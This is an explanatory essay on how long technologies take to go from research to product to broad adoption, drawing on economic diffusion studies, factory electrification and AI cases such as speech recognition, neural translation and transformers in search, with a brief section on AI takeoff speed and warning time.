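# The lag between AI research breakthroughs and broad deployment, and what it implies for takeoff

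## What a deployment lag is and how it is measured

A deployment lag is the time between when a technology first works and when it is widely used. Economists have measured such lags since at least 1957, when Zvi Griliches traced how farmers in the American Midwest took up hybrid corn seed, and they have since covered technologies from steamships to mobile phones. Anyone who wants to forecast how soon new artificial intelligence (AI) methods will change an economy, or how much warning society will have of their dangers, has to assume how long those methods take to spread. These assumptions range from months to half a century, and much of the disagreement seems to come from people measuring different things.

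### The stages and the delays between them

Freeman (*Innovation*, 2018) credits Joseph Schumpeter with the usual division of technical change into invention, innovation and diffusion. Invention is a new method. Innovation is the first usable product built on it or, in Fagerberg's definition (*Innovation*, 2003), the first commercialization of the idea. Adoption is one person's or firm's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the spread of its use through society as more people and firms adopt it.

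Several decades can pass between invention and innovation. Inventors can work anywhere, including universities, but firms bring most products to market, and a firm needs production skills, knowledge of its customers, a distribution system and money as well as the idea. Sometimes a necessary part does not exist yet. Fagerberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci, who reportedly had quite advanced ideas for an airplane but lacked the materials and, above all, an engine. For an AI method, the corresponding delay is the publication-to-product lag, which is the time from the first paper describing the method to the first generally available product that depends on it.

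The wait between a product's launch and a particular customer's decision to use it is a separate delay. Economists often measure an "adoption lag" that runs from a technology's invention to its first use in a given country, firm or group. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026) estimated adoption lags for 31 technologies, using data on 139 countries. An adoption lag already includes the wait for a first product, so adding that wait to it counts the same years twice.

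Diffusion has no obvious finishing line. The share of potential users who have adopted a technology usually traces an S over time, slow at first, then steep, then flat. The standard formula is the logistic curve:

Y(t) = δ₁ / (1 + e^−(δ₂ + δ₃t))

Here Y is the share at time t, δ₁ is the eventual ceiling, δ₃ sets the speed and δ₂ places the curve in time. The curve is steepest at half the ceiling, which it reaches at t = −δ₂/δ₃, so the halfway date is a natural one to quote. But the ceiling may be below 100%. If only 60% of firms will ever adopt a technology, the halfway date arrives when 30% have it. The curve also doesn't measure how much adopters use the technology. A firm that opens a chatbot once a month and a firm that runs its billing through one both count as adopters.

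*AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides by the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan on his work with Sayash Kapoor, splits the path from AI research to broad deployment into four stages and pairs each with a way to measure it. Benchmarks, or standardized tests, measure the first stage, methods, such as large language models (the systems behind chatbots). Uplift studies, which are experiments comparing how well people work with and without a tool, measure the second stage, products, such as an AI code editor. Surveys measure the third, early adoption. Economic indicators measure the fourth, adaptation, in which organizations, laws and habits change. A high benchmark score is therefore evidence about methods, but only weak evidence about the later stages.

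Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that "deployment is not diffusion", where "deployment" narrowly means putting a capability into a product that people can reach. They criticize a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, far faster than Netflix, Spotify or Facebook. Netflix launched with a limited inventory and required a subscription, Spotify was invitation-only at first, and a social network is of little use until other people join. Two months is also too short for anyone to have rebuilt a job around ChatGPT. The objection seems right, although the chart does show how fast access can now spread, and Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that instant access has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

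### Brooks's four time scales

In *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (2026), the roboticist Rodney Brooks gives rough estimates of how long each stage takes. A new research idea takes ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration. Hype moves much faster. He reports that no San Francisco bus carried an advertisement for "AI agents" in mid-2025, but a year later almost all the AI advertisements on buses were about them. Going from a well-engineered product to mass adoption takes twenty years or more, even for software, which costs nothing to copy, because some businesses wait to see how others get on and some don't want to change how they work. Reshaping an economy takes more than fifty years of continuous use at scale, as with domestic electrification and container shipping.

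Brooks thinks people mispredict because they jump from one timescale to another without noticing. Once a research idea works, people often rush to build on it, and major variations appear every six months or so. Someone who expects deployment to move at that pace will expect the economy to change in a year or two, or in ten. Self-driving cars show how long the lag can be. Brooks first heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway outside Munich in 1987. Most people began to see the idea as practical only with a 2007 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. He rode in Google's version in 2012. In 2026 Waymo, which grew out of that project, had a license for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco, a tiny number compared with the city's other cars. Adoption was not much quicker in his software example. Linux, a free version of the Unix operating system, appeared in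 1991, and every computer science graduate student had heard of it within five years, but Microsoft did not adopt it until 2012.

These are a practitioner's rules of thumb. Brooks picked the cases himself, and not all of them fit, since by his own count neural networks, the technique behind today's AI, spent sixty years in research. His habit of giving each stage its own date holds up better, and he follows it in his own forecasts. His table of predictions, kept since January 2018 and most recently reviewed in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, gives three dates for a robot that can get around almost any American home: a laboratory demonstration no earlier than 2026, an expensive product no earlier than 2030 and an affordable one no earlier than 2035. For a conversational agent that keeps track of long-term context, he allowed only two years between demonstration and deployment.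 Brooks reports that he was too optimistic in places, for instance in expecting space-tourism companies to fly customers more than once a week by 2026. However, many of his dates take the form "no earlier than", and a long delay can never prove such a date wrong.

### One technology, many lags

In a hypothetical example, a laboratory shows a proof of concept for a new technology in year 0, and a decisive result convinces the field in year 15. The first product goes on sale in year 18, half of firms use the technology by year 30, and in year 35 economists can measure its effect on productivity. The table lists eight of the ten possible lags between these five dates.

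| Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag in years |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive result | First product | 3 |
| First product | Half of firms | 12 |
| Proof of concept | Decisive result | 15 |
| Decisive result | Half of firms | 15 |
| First product | Measurable productivity | 17 |
| Proof of concept | First product | 18 |
| Proof of concept | Half of firms | 30 |
| Proof of concept | Measurable productivity | 35 |

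An enthusiast can truthfully say that this technology went from breakthrough to market in three years, and a skeptic that it took 35 years to matter. Identical figures can be just as misleading, because two researchers might both report a lag of fifteen years when one measured the period before the decisive result and the other measured the period after it.

Something similar happened in medicine, where people often repeat that research takes 17 years to reach patients. *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* (Morris, Wooding and Grant, 2011) reviewed 23 papers on such delays and found three that arrived at 17 years by measuring different things. One estimated the time from original research to use in practice by adding up results from separate studies of separate phases. Another traced citations back through four generations of papers on the care of newborns. The third measured the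 time from drug discovery to commercialization and gave a range of 10 to 17 years. Only one of the 23 papers followed research all the way to implementation. Delays also varied enormously around the averages, and in one study the middle half of cases spanned 221 years.

How the lag is measured affects estimates of the financial return on research. One estimate for British research on heart disease put the yearly return from better health at 9%, assuming a lag of 17 years. Morris and colleagues report that a lag of 10 years would raise that figure to 13% and a lag of 25 years would lower it to 6%. Energy researchers have also disagreed about how to measure lags. Grubler, Wilson and Nemet (2016), in *Apples, oranges, and consistent comparisons of the temporal dynamics of energy transitions*, objected to an argument that compared slow, worldwide changes of energy system with a few quick and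 mostly incremental ones, using different definitions and measures for each.

People who agree on which event to date may still disagree about when it happened. Freeman notes that one can find many dates for the introduction of the radio or the electronic computer, partly because of national bias. The beginnings of speech recognition are also disputed. Fagerberg raises a deeper difficulty, drawing on a 1986 paper by the engineer Stephen Kline and the economist Nathan Rosenberg. The first version of almost any important innovation is crude and unreliable, and later improvements may matter far more economically than the original launch. The first car on sale, for example, was very different from the one most households eventually bought. A single launch date is therefore a simplification, and a lag measured from it includes the time engineers spent making the product worth having.

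### Three measurement traps

**Choosing the breakthrough in hindsight.** Researchers usually start from a successful product and look back for the work that led to it, so the lag they measure depends on how far back they look. That work may not have stood out at the time. In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks describes one of his own results from forty years ago, which took thirty years to start becoming practical. Its field is now central to drones and agricultural robots, but someone listing breakthroughs in the first decade after the result would have had little reason to include it.

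The rule for dating a technology's invention can change its measured lag, as the data of Fink and colleagues show. They date the electric car to 1973, when General Motors developed a prototype for city driving, although companies had tried to sell electric cars before petrol engines took over. They date the 2G, 3G and 4G mobile networks to the start of public service. The average adoption lag is 37 years for electric cars and 2 years for 4G. Some of that gap is surely real, but the count for electric cars starts before most of the engineering was done, while the count for 4G starts after it was finished. This matters for the paper's finding that lags have fallen especially fast for technologies invented after 1990, because all three technologies in that group are mobile networks dated from launch. The end date can be unreliable too. Thirty-seven years after 1973 is 2010, which is also the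 first year of the paper's data on electric cars, so that average may partly reflect when the records begin.

Fink and colleagues restrict their sample to major technologies that both rich and poor countries have widely adopted. That is reasonable for comparing countries, but it is a poor basis for forecasting a method whose success is still in doubt, because the resulting average covers only technologies that caught on. Brooks points out that the companies formed to build Hyperloop, a scheme for sending passengers through tubes at high speed, have all shut down. Hyperloop therefore has no adoption lag to include in an average. Leaving out such cases makes adoption look quicker and more certain than it was before anyone knew which technologies would succeed.

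**Leaving out technologies that are still spreading** makes the average lag look too short. Suppose ten technologies invented in 2010 will reach half of firms after 4, 8, 12 and so on up to 40 years, an average of 22. A researcher who looks at the end of 2026 finds that only four have reached that point, after 4, 8, 12 and 16 years, and calculates an average of 10. The usual remedy is to include the other six and record each lag as "at least 16 years", as medical statisticians do with patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

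This problem affects recent technologies most. Fink and colleagues' two-year average for 4G is based on only 32 of 139 countries. The other 107 are not all late adopters, since at least some are absent because of missing data or discarded estimates, but the average is a poor guide to them. Almost every figure for generative AI has the same weakness for now.

### Takeoff and warning time

People disagree about how long takeoff, the passage from significant AI to transformative AI, will last. In *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, Davidson (2023) asks how long it will take to get from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. This is capability takeoff, as distinct from impact takeoff, which concerns AI's actual effects on the world. In the full *Takeoff speeds report*, Davidson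 suggests measuring impact takeoff from when AI adds about $5 trillion a year to world output until there is a change on the scale of the industrial revolution, such as a roughly tenfold rise in the rate of growth. He calls start and end points of this sort "pretty arbitrary", so the measured length of takeoff, like that of a deployment lag, depends partly on which end point is chosen.

Deployment lags affect impact takeoff most directly. If regulation and safety concerns delay the use of advanced AI and ease only over decades, capability can grow quickly while its effects build slowly. Davidson points out that impact takeoff could instead be faster than capability takeoff if more advanced systems spread with shorter delays, because their effects would arrive closer together. Lags can also slow capability takeoff. *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, a set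 of slides on the same framework, describes a loop in which better AI automates more tasks, the economic gains attract investment, and the investment pays for better AI. Delays in deploying AI slow this loop, though an AI company can use its own models for research without waiting for anyone else to adopt them.

Warning time is the time between the first clear, widely visible sign of a danger and the date the danger becomes real. A long lag lengthens it only if the danger depends on wide use. Davidson warns that economic signs may appear long after AI developers have built dangerous capabilities. In the invented example, suppose both the public and the field notice the decisive result in year 15, and the danger arrives in year 30, when half of firms depend on the technology. Society then has fifteen years to prepare. If instead a handful of skilled users can do serious harm with the first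 product, in year 18, society has three years. A government that waits for the productivity statistics to change, in year 35, will be seventeen years late.

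## How long earlier technologies took to spread

### Hybrid corn and the S-curve

Griliches's study of hybrid corn is still the standard example of how a technology spreads. For each area, he fitted a logistic curve to the share of corn land planted with hybrid seed. The areas differed in when adoption began, how fast it rose and where it leveled off. Some areas started late mainly because breeders had to develop separate hybrids for each growing region, rather than because farmers were reluctant. In 1961 the economist Edwin Mansfield applied similar methods to twelve innovations in coal mining, steel, brewing and railroads. Fink and colleagues point out that most of these required buyers to invest in new equipment, which corn seed did not.

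In the logistic formula, δ₃ determines how fast a technology spreads. The share reaches a fraction f of its ceiling when δ₂ + δ₃t = ln(f / (1 − f)). The right-hand side is about −2.2 at 10% of the ceiling and +2.2 at 90%, so going from 10% to 90% takes about 4.4/δ₃ years. That is about nine years if δ₃ is 0.5 and about 29 years if it is 0.15.

Economists explain the S shape in two main ways. In one, potential adopters differ in size, skills or costs, so the technology becomes worth buying at a different time for each. In the other, people learn about the technology from those who already have it, so adoption spreads like an infection. It starts slowly because there are few people to learn from, and slows again once few are left to learn. Both explanations can produce the same curve, so a good fit to the data is little evidence of which bottleneck is holding adoption back.

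Technologies also don't follow a logistic S-curve when their spread is measured by intensity of use instead of the share of people who have adopted them. *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) found this in data on about 115 technologies in more than 150 countries. The share of adopters can't exceed 100%, but a country's electricity use can keep rising long after every home has a connection.

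### Telling a late start from shallow use

A country may have few telephones because they arrived late or because the people who could have them make little use of them. Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found a way to separate the two, which they used to estimate adoption lags for 15 technologies in 166 countries. They assumed that each technology has one underlying curve, which a late start moves to the right and shallow use moves down. Leaving out an adjustment for income per person, the curve is:

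ln(use / GDP) = a + bt + c · ln(t − τ − D)

Here τ is the year of invention, D is the country's adoption lag, and a is the height of its curve, while b and c are the same for every country. The last term represents the arrival of successive versions of the technology, the first few of which add proportionally more than later ones. It adds c / (t − τ − D) to annual growth. If c is 1, this term adds 20 percentage points a year for a country that began five years ago and 5 for one that began twenty years ago. How fast the curve is flattening therefore indicates when the country started, regardless of its level of use. Once the start date is known, the height of the curve indicates intensity.

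An earlier draft, Comin and Hobijn (2008), illustrates the method with steam and motor ships, which it dates to an American patent of 1788. The estimated starting dates are 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Japan started 33 years after Argentina but later used the ships more intensively. The fitted curve explains only 14% of the variation in Japan's tonnage, because the Second World War destroyed almost all of the country's merchant fleet.

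These lags are inferred from the shape of a curve, and some look odd if read as dates of first use. Comin and Hobijn date the invention of electricity to 1882, when a commercial power station opened in New York, yet their estimates imply that electricity took 20 years to reach the United States. The estimates also imply that passenger railways reached the country in 1882, thirteen years after the first transcontinental line opened. The lag seems better treated as a measure of how far a country trails in adopting successive versions of a technology, somewhat distorted by gaps in the records. In the draft, Comin and Hobijn discarded about a third of their estimates because they were too imprecise or put adoption more than ten years before invention. Fink and colleagues, who use a later version of the method, kept 57% of theirs.

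### How long the lags are

Comin and Hobijn estimate an average adoption lag of 45 years. A draft of their paper reported a mean of 47 years and a median of 35, so a minority of very long lags pulls the average up. Fink and colleagues studied about twice as many technologies and found a mean of 41 years and a median of 36. A tenth of their lags are 7 years or less, and another tenth are 81 years or more.

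Fink and colleagues report in their abstract that lags fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The second number doesn't match their results, which include only two technologies from after 2000, the 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years. Their estimates average about 55 years for technologies from before 1950 and about 16.5 years for all later ones, so the "15 years" probably applies to all technologies invented since 1950.

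A worldwide average lag is a poor guide to when a technology will arrive in the country that leads in it. Comin and Hobijn's 2008 draft has enough detail to work out lags for the United States alone.

| Technology | Invention | Mean lag, all countries (years) | Lag, United States (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steam and motor ships | 1788 | 118 | 25 |
| Telephone | 1876 | 54 | 2 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 57 | 20 |
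| Cars | 1885 | 46 | 15 |
| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 | 8 |
| Cellphones | 1973 | 15 | 10 |
| Internet | 1983 | 8 | 5 |

Across all 15 technologies, the American lag averages about 21 years, less than half the worldwide figure. For the five invented since 1950, it averages about 7 years. The United States adopted all of them early and often invented them.

The lag depends even more on the type of technology than on the country. In the draft, differences between technologies directly account for 54% of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18%. Fink and colleagues date both the solar cell and the kidney transplant to 1954, but the solar cell's average lag is 56 years and the kidney transplant's is 14.

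Lags have nevertheless shortened for two centuries. Comin and Hobijn find that a technology invented ten years later arrives 4.3 years sooner on average. The slope is nearly the same before and after 1950, so the acceleration began long before computers. They add that the trend cannot continue forever. If it had continued in a straight line from the internet's average lag of 8 years, the lag would already have reached zero, for technologies invented about two decades after the internet. Fink and colleagues instead fit a percentage decline, which never reaches zero. Across all countries, they find that the lag shrinks by about 1.1% with each later year of invention, which halves it roughly every 60 years. Among advanced economies, the decline is only about 0.7% a year, and halving takes about a century.

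Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, studied 25 technologies and found that the gap between rich and poor countries has narrowed in when they start using a technology but widened in how much they use it. After allowing for income, they put intensity of use in non-Western countries at 47% of the Western level. Fink and colleagues put intensity of use in developing economies at 53% of the level in advanced ones. Both averages appear to include the rich countries themselves. Without those countries, the figures are roughly 36% and 43%.

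Western incomes were 1.9 times non-Western incomes in 1820 and 7.2 times in 2000. In Comin and Mestieri's model, differences in how technologies spread account for about three quarters of this increase. Much of the divergence in the nineteenth century is explained by technologies arriving late in non-Western countries. In the twentieth century, technologies reached poor countries sooner, and the main cause was that those countries used them less intensively. If AI follows this pattern, early adoption in a country will be weak evidence that its economy is about to change.

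Mobile networks seem to be an exception when measured by access, which is a poor guide to how much people use them. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use 4G about 35% more intensively than advanced ones, and they see this as evidence that poorer countries have skipped the fixed telephone line. But their data count everyone who lives within reach of a network, whether or not they own a phone.

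### Electrifying the factory

By 1990, computers were widespread but had not raised measured productivity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer*, published that year, the economic historian Paul David found a precedent for this puzzle in the electrification of American factories.

*From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how factories were powered before electricity. A single steam engine or water wheel usually drove the whole factory by turning iron or steel shafts, typically three inches thick, that hung from the ceiling and ran the length of each floor. Leather belts carried power from these shafts to shorter ones and then to the machines, which had to stand in rows parallel to the main shaft. All the shafts turned from morning to night, even when few machines were working, and a breakdown could stop the entire plant. Workers had to fill thousands of oilers and keep tightening the belts.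 Fire could spread through the holes in the ceiling where belts ran between floors. An account of David's paper by History News Network adds that owners stacked factories on many floors around the engine and that the belts all ran at the same speed.

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery in 1883. Early motors usually supplied less than one horsepower, too little for most work. In 1885, Frank Sprague introduced larger, reliable ones. Printers and textile and clothing makers were among the first to buy motors, because they valued cleanliness and steady speed. Most of these buyers replaced only the steam engine and kept the shafts, belts and pulleys. At one mill in Taftville, Connecticut, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.

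Devine thinks these owners were being reasonable. The shafts were already in place, everyone knew how to maintain them, and changing only the power source was a cheap improvement. In 1891 steam was still cheaper than electricity for plants that needed a lot of power. Electricity was attractive mainly because it could bring power from a distant river or coal depot, and few people yet thought of using it to distribute power inside the building.

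By the mid-to-late 1890s, some manufacturers were trying group drive, in which each cluster of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. The last step was unit drive, in which every machine had its own motor and the overhead shafts were no longer needed. David explained that owners could then put up lighter, single-story buildings and arrange machines in the order that materials moved through the plant. But to get these benefits, a firm needed a new layout and often a new building. Many firms had old factories that still worked, and scrapping them early was seldom profitable.

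Around 1900, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the power used to drive factory machinery, and only 3% of homes had electric light, according to figures from David's paper given in Faster, Please!'s *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT*. Devine reports that motors made up about 78% of factory capacity by 1929. A logistic curve through 5% in 1900 and 78% in 1929, with a ceiling of 100%, reaches 50% in 1920 and takes about 30 years to rise from 10% to 90%. The 1920 midpoint agrees with Devine's statement that electricity had overtaken steam by that year.

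According to figures Devine takes from the economist John Kendrick, manufacturing output per hour of work grew by 28% in the twenty years to 1919 and by 72% in the next ten. Output per unit of capital fell by half between 1879 and 1919, then began to recover. The faster growth in output per hour began about 36 years after the first factory motor, when roughly half of capacity was electric. Economists now use the term "productivity J-curve" for a pattern in which measured productivity stalls or dips while firms reorganize, then rises.

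It is less certain how much of the surge came from electricity. Labor markets, management methods and general economic conditions also changed in the 1920s, and it is hard to separate their effects from those of the new factories using national totals. Data on individual plants would help, but *Gains from factory electrification* (2025) explains that the original records of the US manufacturing census no longer exist. It uses state reports on North Carolina factories from 1905 to 1926 instead. David's account fits the timing, and its mechanism is believable, since I-beams and brick wear out slowly. But one country's experience with one technology is weak evidence for a general law of forty-year delays.

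### From research to first use

All of these measurements start with an invention that someone had already shown to work. Fewer studies cover the earlier step from academic research to a product.

In 1991, Mansfield reported a survey of 76 large American firms about the products and processes they had introduced between 1975 and 1985. The firms said that about a tenth of their innovations would have been substantially delayed without recent academic research. For these, the average time from the research to commercial introduction was about seven years. But Mansfield defined "recent" as within the previous fifteen years, so the average excludes longer lags.

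In a 1990 paper, the economist James Adams looked for the effect of academic science on productivity across manufacturing industries and found a lag of roughly 20 years. His result is compatible with Mansfield's because he measured the lag to a much later point. A product has to spread before it can affect the productivity of an industry.

WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026), from the United Nations agency for intellectual property, gives a third figure, an average of 10 years between a scientific article's publication and its first citation in a patent. An average of this kind leaves out articles that no patent has cited, and a patent may never lead to a product. The 17-year figure for medical research, which Morris and colleagues traced to several different measurements, is the least useful of these figures for AI because drugs go through years of clinical trials that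 most software does not need.

### How far the record applies to AI

The average lag of 40 to 45 years is a poor forecast for AI in the countries that develop it. That average includes places that received steamships and railways a century late, and the American record since 1950 suggests that a technology arrives in under ten years. The longer figure is more relevant to questions about the whole world, but even there it mostly reflects inventions from before 1950.

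AI also requires less new equipment from its users than most of these technologies did. WIPO contrasts the telegraph and the car, which took about four decades to reach countries around the world, with ChatGPT, which had users in virtually every country within days of its release in November 2022. People already had the phones, computers and internet connections they needed to use it. The comparison exaggerates the difference because it measures the telegraph and the car from their invention, but ChatGPT from the launch of a finished product. It also compares lags estimated by a model with the time it took for a first user to appear. Even so, these differences in method can't fully explain a gap between decades and days.

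Some recent technologies have also spread slowly. WIPO reports that genetically modified crops take about 16.5 years on average to get from discovery to regulatory approval, and that solar power needed more than half a century to reach a significant share of its market. Rules can affect the speed of adoption as much as equipment does. Genetically modified cotton took about ten years to cover 80% of cotton land in the United States but five in South Africa, partly because South Africa had a simpler approval process. The lags for an AI system that writes emails and one that controls a power station could differ as much as those for the internet and solar power.

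Electrification is harder to dismiss as a precedent, because factories were held back for so long by the need to reorganize around the motor. A firm adopting software doesn't have to wait for an old building to wear out, but it still has to change jobs, procedures and lines of responsibility, and the adoption-lag data don't show that firms have become faster at this. The personal computer is the closest precedent. Comin and Hobijn estimate that it reached the United States around 1981, and David was still trying to explain the missing productivity gains in 1990. American productivity growth picked up only in the second half of the 1990s, about fifteen years after the computer's estimated arrival. That is less than half of the 36 years between the first factory motor and the surge of the 1920s, but about twice the computer's adoption lag.

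## From paper to product in speech, translation, text and images

AI is a good field for studying the step from research to product, because researchers post dated papers and companies usually announce launches. For the methods behind modern speech recognition, translation, chatbots and image generators, the time from publication to first product ranged from eight months to about thirty years. Most of the variation comes from how long a method took to work well. Once a method clearly outperformed the alternatives, a product usually followed within three years.

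### Speech recognition

A conventional speech recognizer cuts a recording into 10-millisecond slices. An acoustic model estimates which sound the speaker is making in each slice, and other components turn the sequence of sounds into likely words. For about thirty years, engineers estimated the sounds with Gaussian mixture models, which describe each sound as a blend of bell curves. A deep neural network trained on transcribed recordings does the same job by passing the slices through many layers of simple units.

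Researchers first tried neural networks for speech recognition in the late 1980s. *Speech Recognition and Deep Learning* (Vanhoucke, 2012), a post announcing Google's use of them, cites a paper from March 1989 and describes what followed as a "20-year dry-spell". According to *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012), the hardware and training methods of the time couldn't handle many layers and large amounts of data, and networks with a single hidden layer didn't improve on Gaussian mixtures enough to replace them. During the dry spell, engineers still used small networks to supply extra inputs to the older models.

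From about 2009, Hinton's group in Toronto got good results with deep networks on a small standard test. The decisive result came in the summer of 2010, when George Dahl, a Toronto researcher interning at Microsoft, helped Dong Yu and Li Deng apply deep networks to Bing voice search. In Knies's *DNN Research Improves Bing Voice Search*, Yu recalls being too excited to sleep the night of the result. Hinton and colleagues report that the network, trained on 24 hours of speech, got 69.6% of sentences right, compared with 63.8% for a strong conventional system. Microsoft's researchers then cut the share of wrong words on a public test of telephone conversations from 27.4% to 18.5%.

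Microsoft presented these results in May and August 2011 and brought the method to market in June 2012, in a service that makes audio and video recordings searchable. Knies, in *Deep-Neural-Network Speech Recognition Debuts*, describes the service as the first commercial product to use deep networks for speech recognition, and a link on Microsoft's page for the service dates the announcement to June 14. Google followed within weeks, in the Jelly Bean version of Android. Vanhoucke announced in August that the change had cut errors by more than 20%. His team was due to present the research at a conference a month later, after the product was already in use.

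Bing voice search, where deep networks had first succeeded, apparently didn't use them until 2013. So the same breakthrough took about two years to reach one Microsoft product and about three to reach another. Speed may partly explain the difference, because a service can index recordings overnight but someone talking to a phone expects an immediate answer. According to Hinton and colleagues, a deep network could need 1.6 seconds to process one second of speech. Engineers cut this to 0.21 seconds by storing the network's numbers less precisely and using faster processor instructions.

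Recurrent networks took longer to reach users. A recurrent network carries information forward from one slice to the next, which suits speech because each sound depends on those before it. *Long Short-Term Memory dramatically improves Google Voice etc* (2015) dates the two main ideas to 1997 and 2006. The first, long short-term memory (LSTM), is a design that retains information for longer. The second, connectionist temporal classification (CTC), lets a network output a sequence of sounds without labeling every slice.

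Google's researchers have given conflicting dates for the launch of LSTM networks. Beaufays (2015), in *The neural networks behind Google Voice transcription*, wrote that they first appeared in Android in May 2012. A month later, Sak, Senior and colleagues (2015), including Beaufays, wrote in *Google voice search* that Google's 2012 models were ordinary deep networks and that the recurrent ones came later. The second account fits the research record better. In *Long Short-Term Memory Based Recurrent Neural Network Architectures*, first submitted in November 2013, Sak, Senior and Beaufays (2014) described their work as the first use of LSTM for large-vocabulary speech recognition, as far as they knew. May 2012 is presumably when the ordinary deep networks launched. LSTM must have reached Google's users between late 2013 and mid-2015, sixteen to eighteen years after its invention.

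In 2013 a Toronto group combined CTC with deep LSTM networks and got the best results yet on a small test of phoneme recognition. Google launched CTC in voice search in September 2015, nine years after the first paper on it. The launch came only two months after the same team's paper, *Fast and Accurate Recurrent Neural Network Acoustic Models for Speech Recognition* (Sak, Senior and colleagues, 2015). The team said the tricky part was getting the models to run in real time, which they did by feeding in larger chunks of audio and running the calculations less often. The trained network also delayed each output by about 300 milliseconds, because processing more of the recording made its predictions more accurate. Users would have noticed the delay, so the team retrained the network to respond sooner.

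*An All-Neural On-Device Speech Recognizer* (Schalkwyk, 2019) describes a later launch for which size was the main obstacle. The older system needed a search graph of almost 2 gigabytes, too big for a phone, so recordings had to go to Google's servers. Schalkwyk's team replaced it with a single network compressed to 80 megabytes. The new recognizer used a method from 2012, so the lag was about seven years, and at first it worked only in American English on Google's Pixel phones.

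### Machine translation

Google Translate began in 2006 with phrase-based translation, a statistical method that splits a sentence into words and phrases and translates them largely separately. In September 2014, Google researchers published a sequence-to-sequence model, in which one recurrent network reads the whole sentence and a second generates the translation one word at a time. It broke down on long sentences, because all the information about the sentence had to pass through the first network's final state. The same month, researchers in Montreal published a remedy called attention, which lets the second network refer back to every word of the original. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (Wu, Schuster et al., 2016) mentions earlier attempts to translate with a single trained system, which had limited success, so the idea predates 2014 but only began to work then.

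The Chinese search company Baidu was quickest to market. *Baidu Translate* (He, 2015) reports that the company launched neural translation between Chinese and English on May 20, 2015, eight months after the 2014 papers. Baidu combined the new system with its statistical one and also offered an offline version for phones. Scientific American's *Deep Learning Boosts Google Translate Tool* describes Google's system, from September 2016, as the first widely available one based on deep learning. That seems wrong unless Baidu's mixture of methods disqualifies it, since Baidu's service was certainly widely available. It had 500 million users in February 2016 and handled more than 100 million requests a day, according to China Daily's *Will translation software sound the death knell for interpreters?* (2016), though these figures cover all 27 of its languages.

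In China News Service's *吴华博士讲解百度机器翻译技术*, Wu Hua, who led Baidu's language technology, contrasted the eight months with the roughly fifteen years statistical translation took to get from its first papers to a large online service. The comparison is a little unfair to the older method. Researchers proposed statistical translation in the early 1990s, when hardly anyone used the web and no online translation service existed. Baidu had been running such a service since 2011 and could add neural translation to it.

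Google began its own project in September 2015. It expected to take three years to launch but took 13.5 months, according to Schuster's *Moving to Neural Machine Translation at Google* (2017). Chinese-to-English translation went live after a year. Eight languages had the new system by November 2016 and 97 by August 2017. Other developers were also using the 2014 methods, but Wu and colleagues write that neural translation had lagged behind the best phrase-based systems because it was slow, handled rare words badly, and sometimes left out part of a sentence.

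The team split rare words into pieces, such as "feud" into "fe" and "ud", so that the network could build words it had hardly ever seen. Google had already developed this technique for voice search in Japanese and Korean. To discourage omissions, the team adjusted the scoring of candidate translations to favor those that covered the whole original. An early version took 10 seconds to translate a sentence, and two months of improvements to the algorithms and hardware cut this to 0.2 seconds. Le and Schuster (2016), in *A Neural Network for Machine Translation, at Production Scale*, give much of the credit to Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips that it had designed for machine learning.

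Google also moved quickly because the improvement was large. In tests on simple, isolated sentences, the new system made 60% fewer errors on average than the old one. Schuster reports that some gains matched those of the previous ten years combined. Google launched the system despite known faults, and Le and Schuster warned that it could still drop words and mistranslate names in ways no human translator would.

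Baidu moved nearly as fast with simultaneous translation, which starts before the speaker has finished. Slator, a news site covering the language industry, reports that the technology went from a research paper in 2018 to a service for software developers in August 2019. Slator also thought the method was less of a breakthrough than Baidu had suggested, so a short lag doesn't show that a product is good.

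### Transformers in search engines

A transformer processes all the words in a passage at once. For each word, it calculates how relevant every other word is and gives more weight to information from the more relevant ones. A recurrent network has to read words one after another, so a transformer makes better use of chips that do many calculations in parallel, and engineers can train it on far more text.

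Eight Google researchers published the transformer design in June 2017. Few people saw its importance. Quanta Magazine interviewed 19 language researchers for a 2025 oral history, and one remembered his team dismissing transformers as "just a flash in the pan". Christopher Potts of Stanford thinks nobody could have predicted the paper's effect from reading it. Schuster's December 2017 talk covered transformers at the end, under a heading about what might come next from research.

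The decisive result was BERT, a transformer that Google released in October 2018 and that soon broke records on many language tests. Bing started using large transformers in April 2019, according to Microsoft's *Bing delivers its largest improvement in search experience using Azure GPUs* (2019). Google Search followed that October. 9to5Google (2019) reported that BERT would help Google understand one in ten queries, at first only in American English. *Google Says Its Latest Tech Tweak Provides Better Search Results. Here's How* (Abril, 2019) quotes a Google vice president who considered it the most positive change to search in five years. Transformers therefore reached Bing 22 months after the first transformer paper, and Google Search after 28. Some company may have used them earlier without announcing it, because users seldom notice when a component changes.

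The main difficulty was running the models on a practical amount of hardware. Microsoft reports that even a cut-down, three-layer BERT took 77 milliseconds per calculation on twenty processor cores. Bing eventually needed more than a million of these calculations a second, which would have required about 77,000 sets of twenty cores. Engineers moved the model to graphics processors (GPUs) and rewrote its code, which raised throughput about 800 times. They could then apply it to every Bing query worldwide with a little over 2,000 virtual machines.

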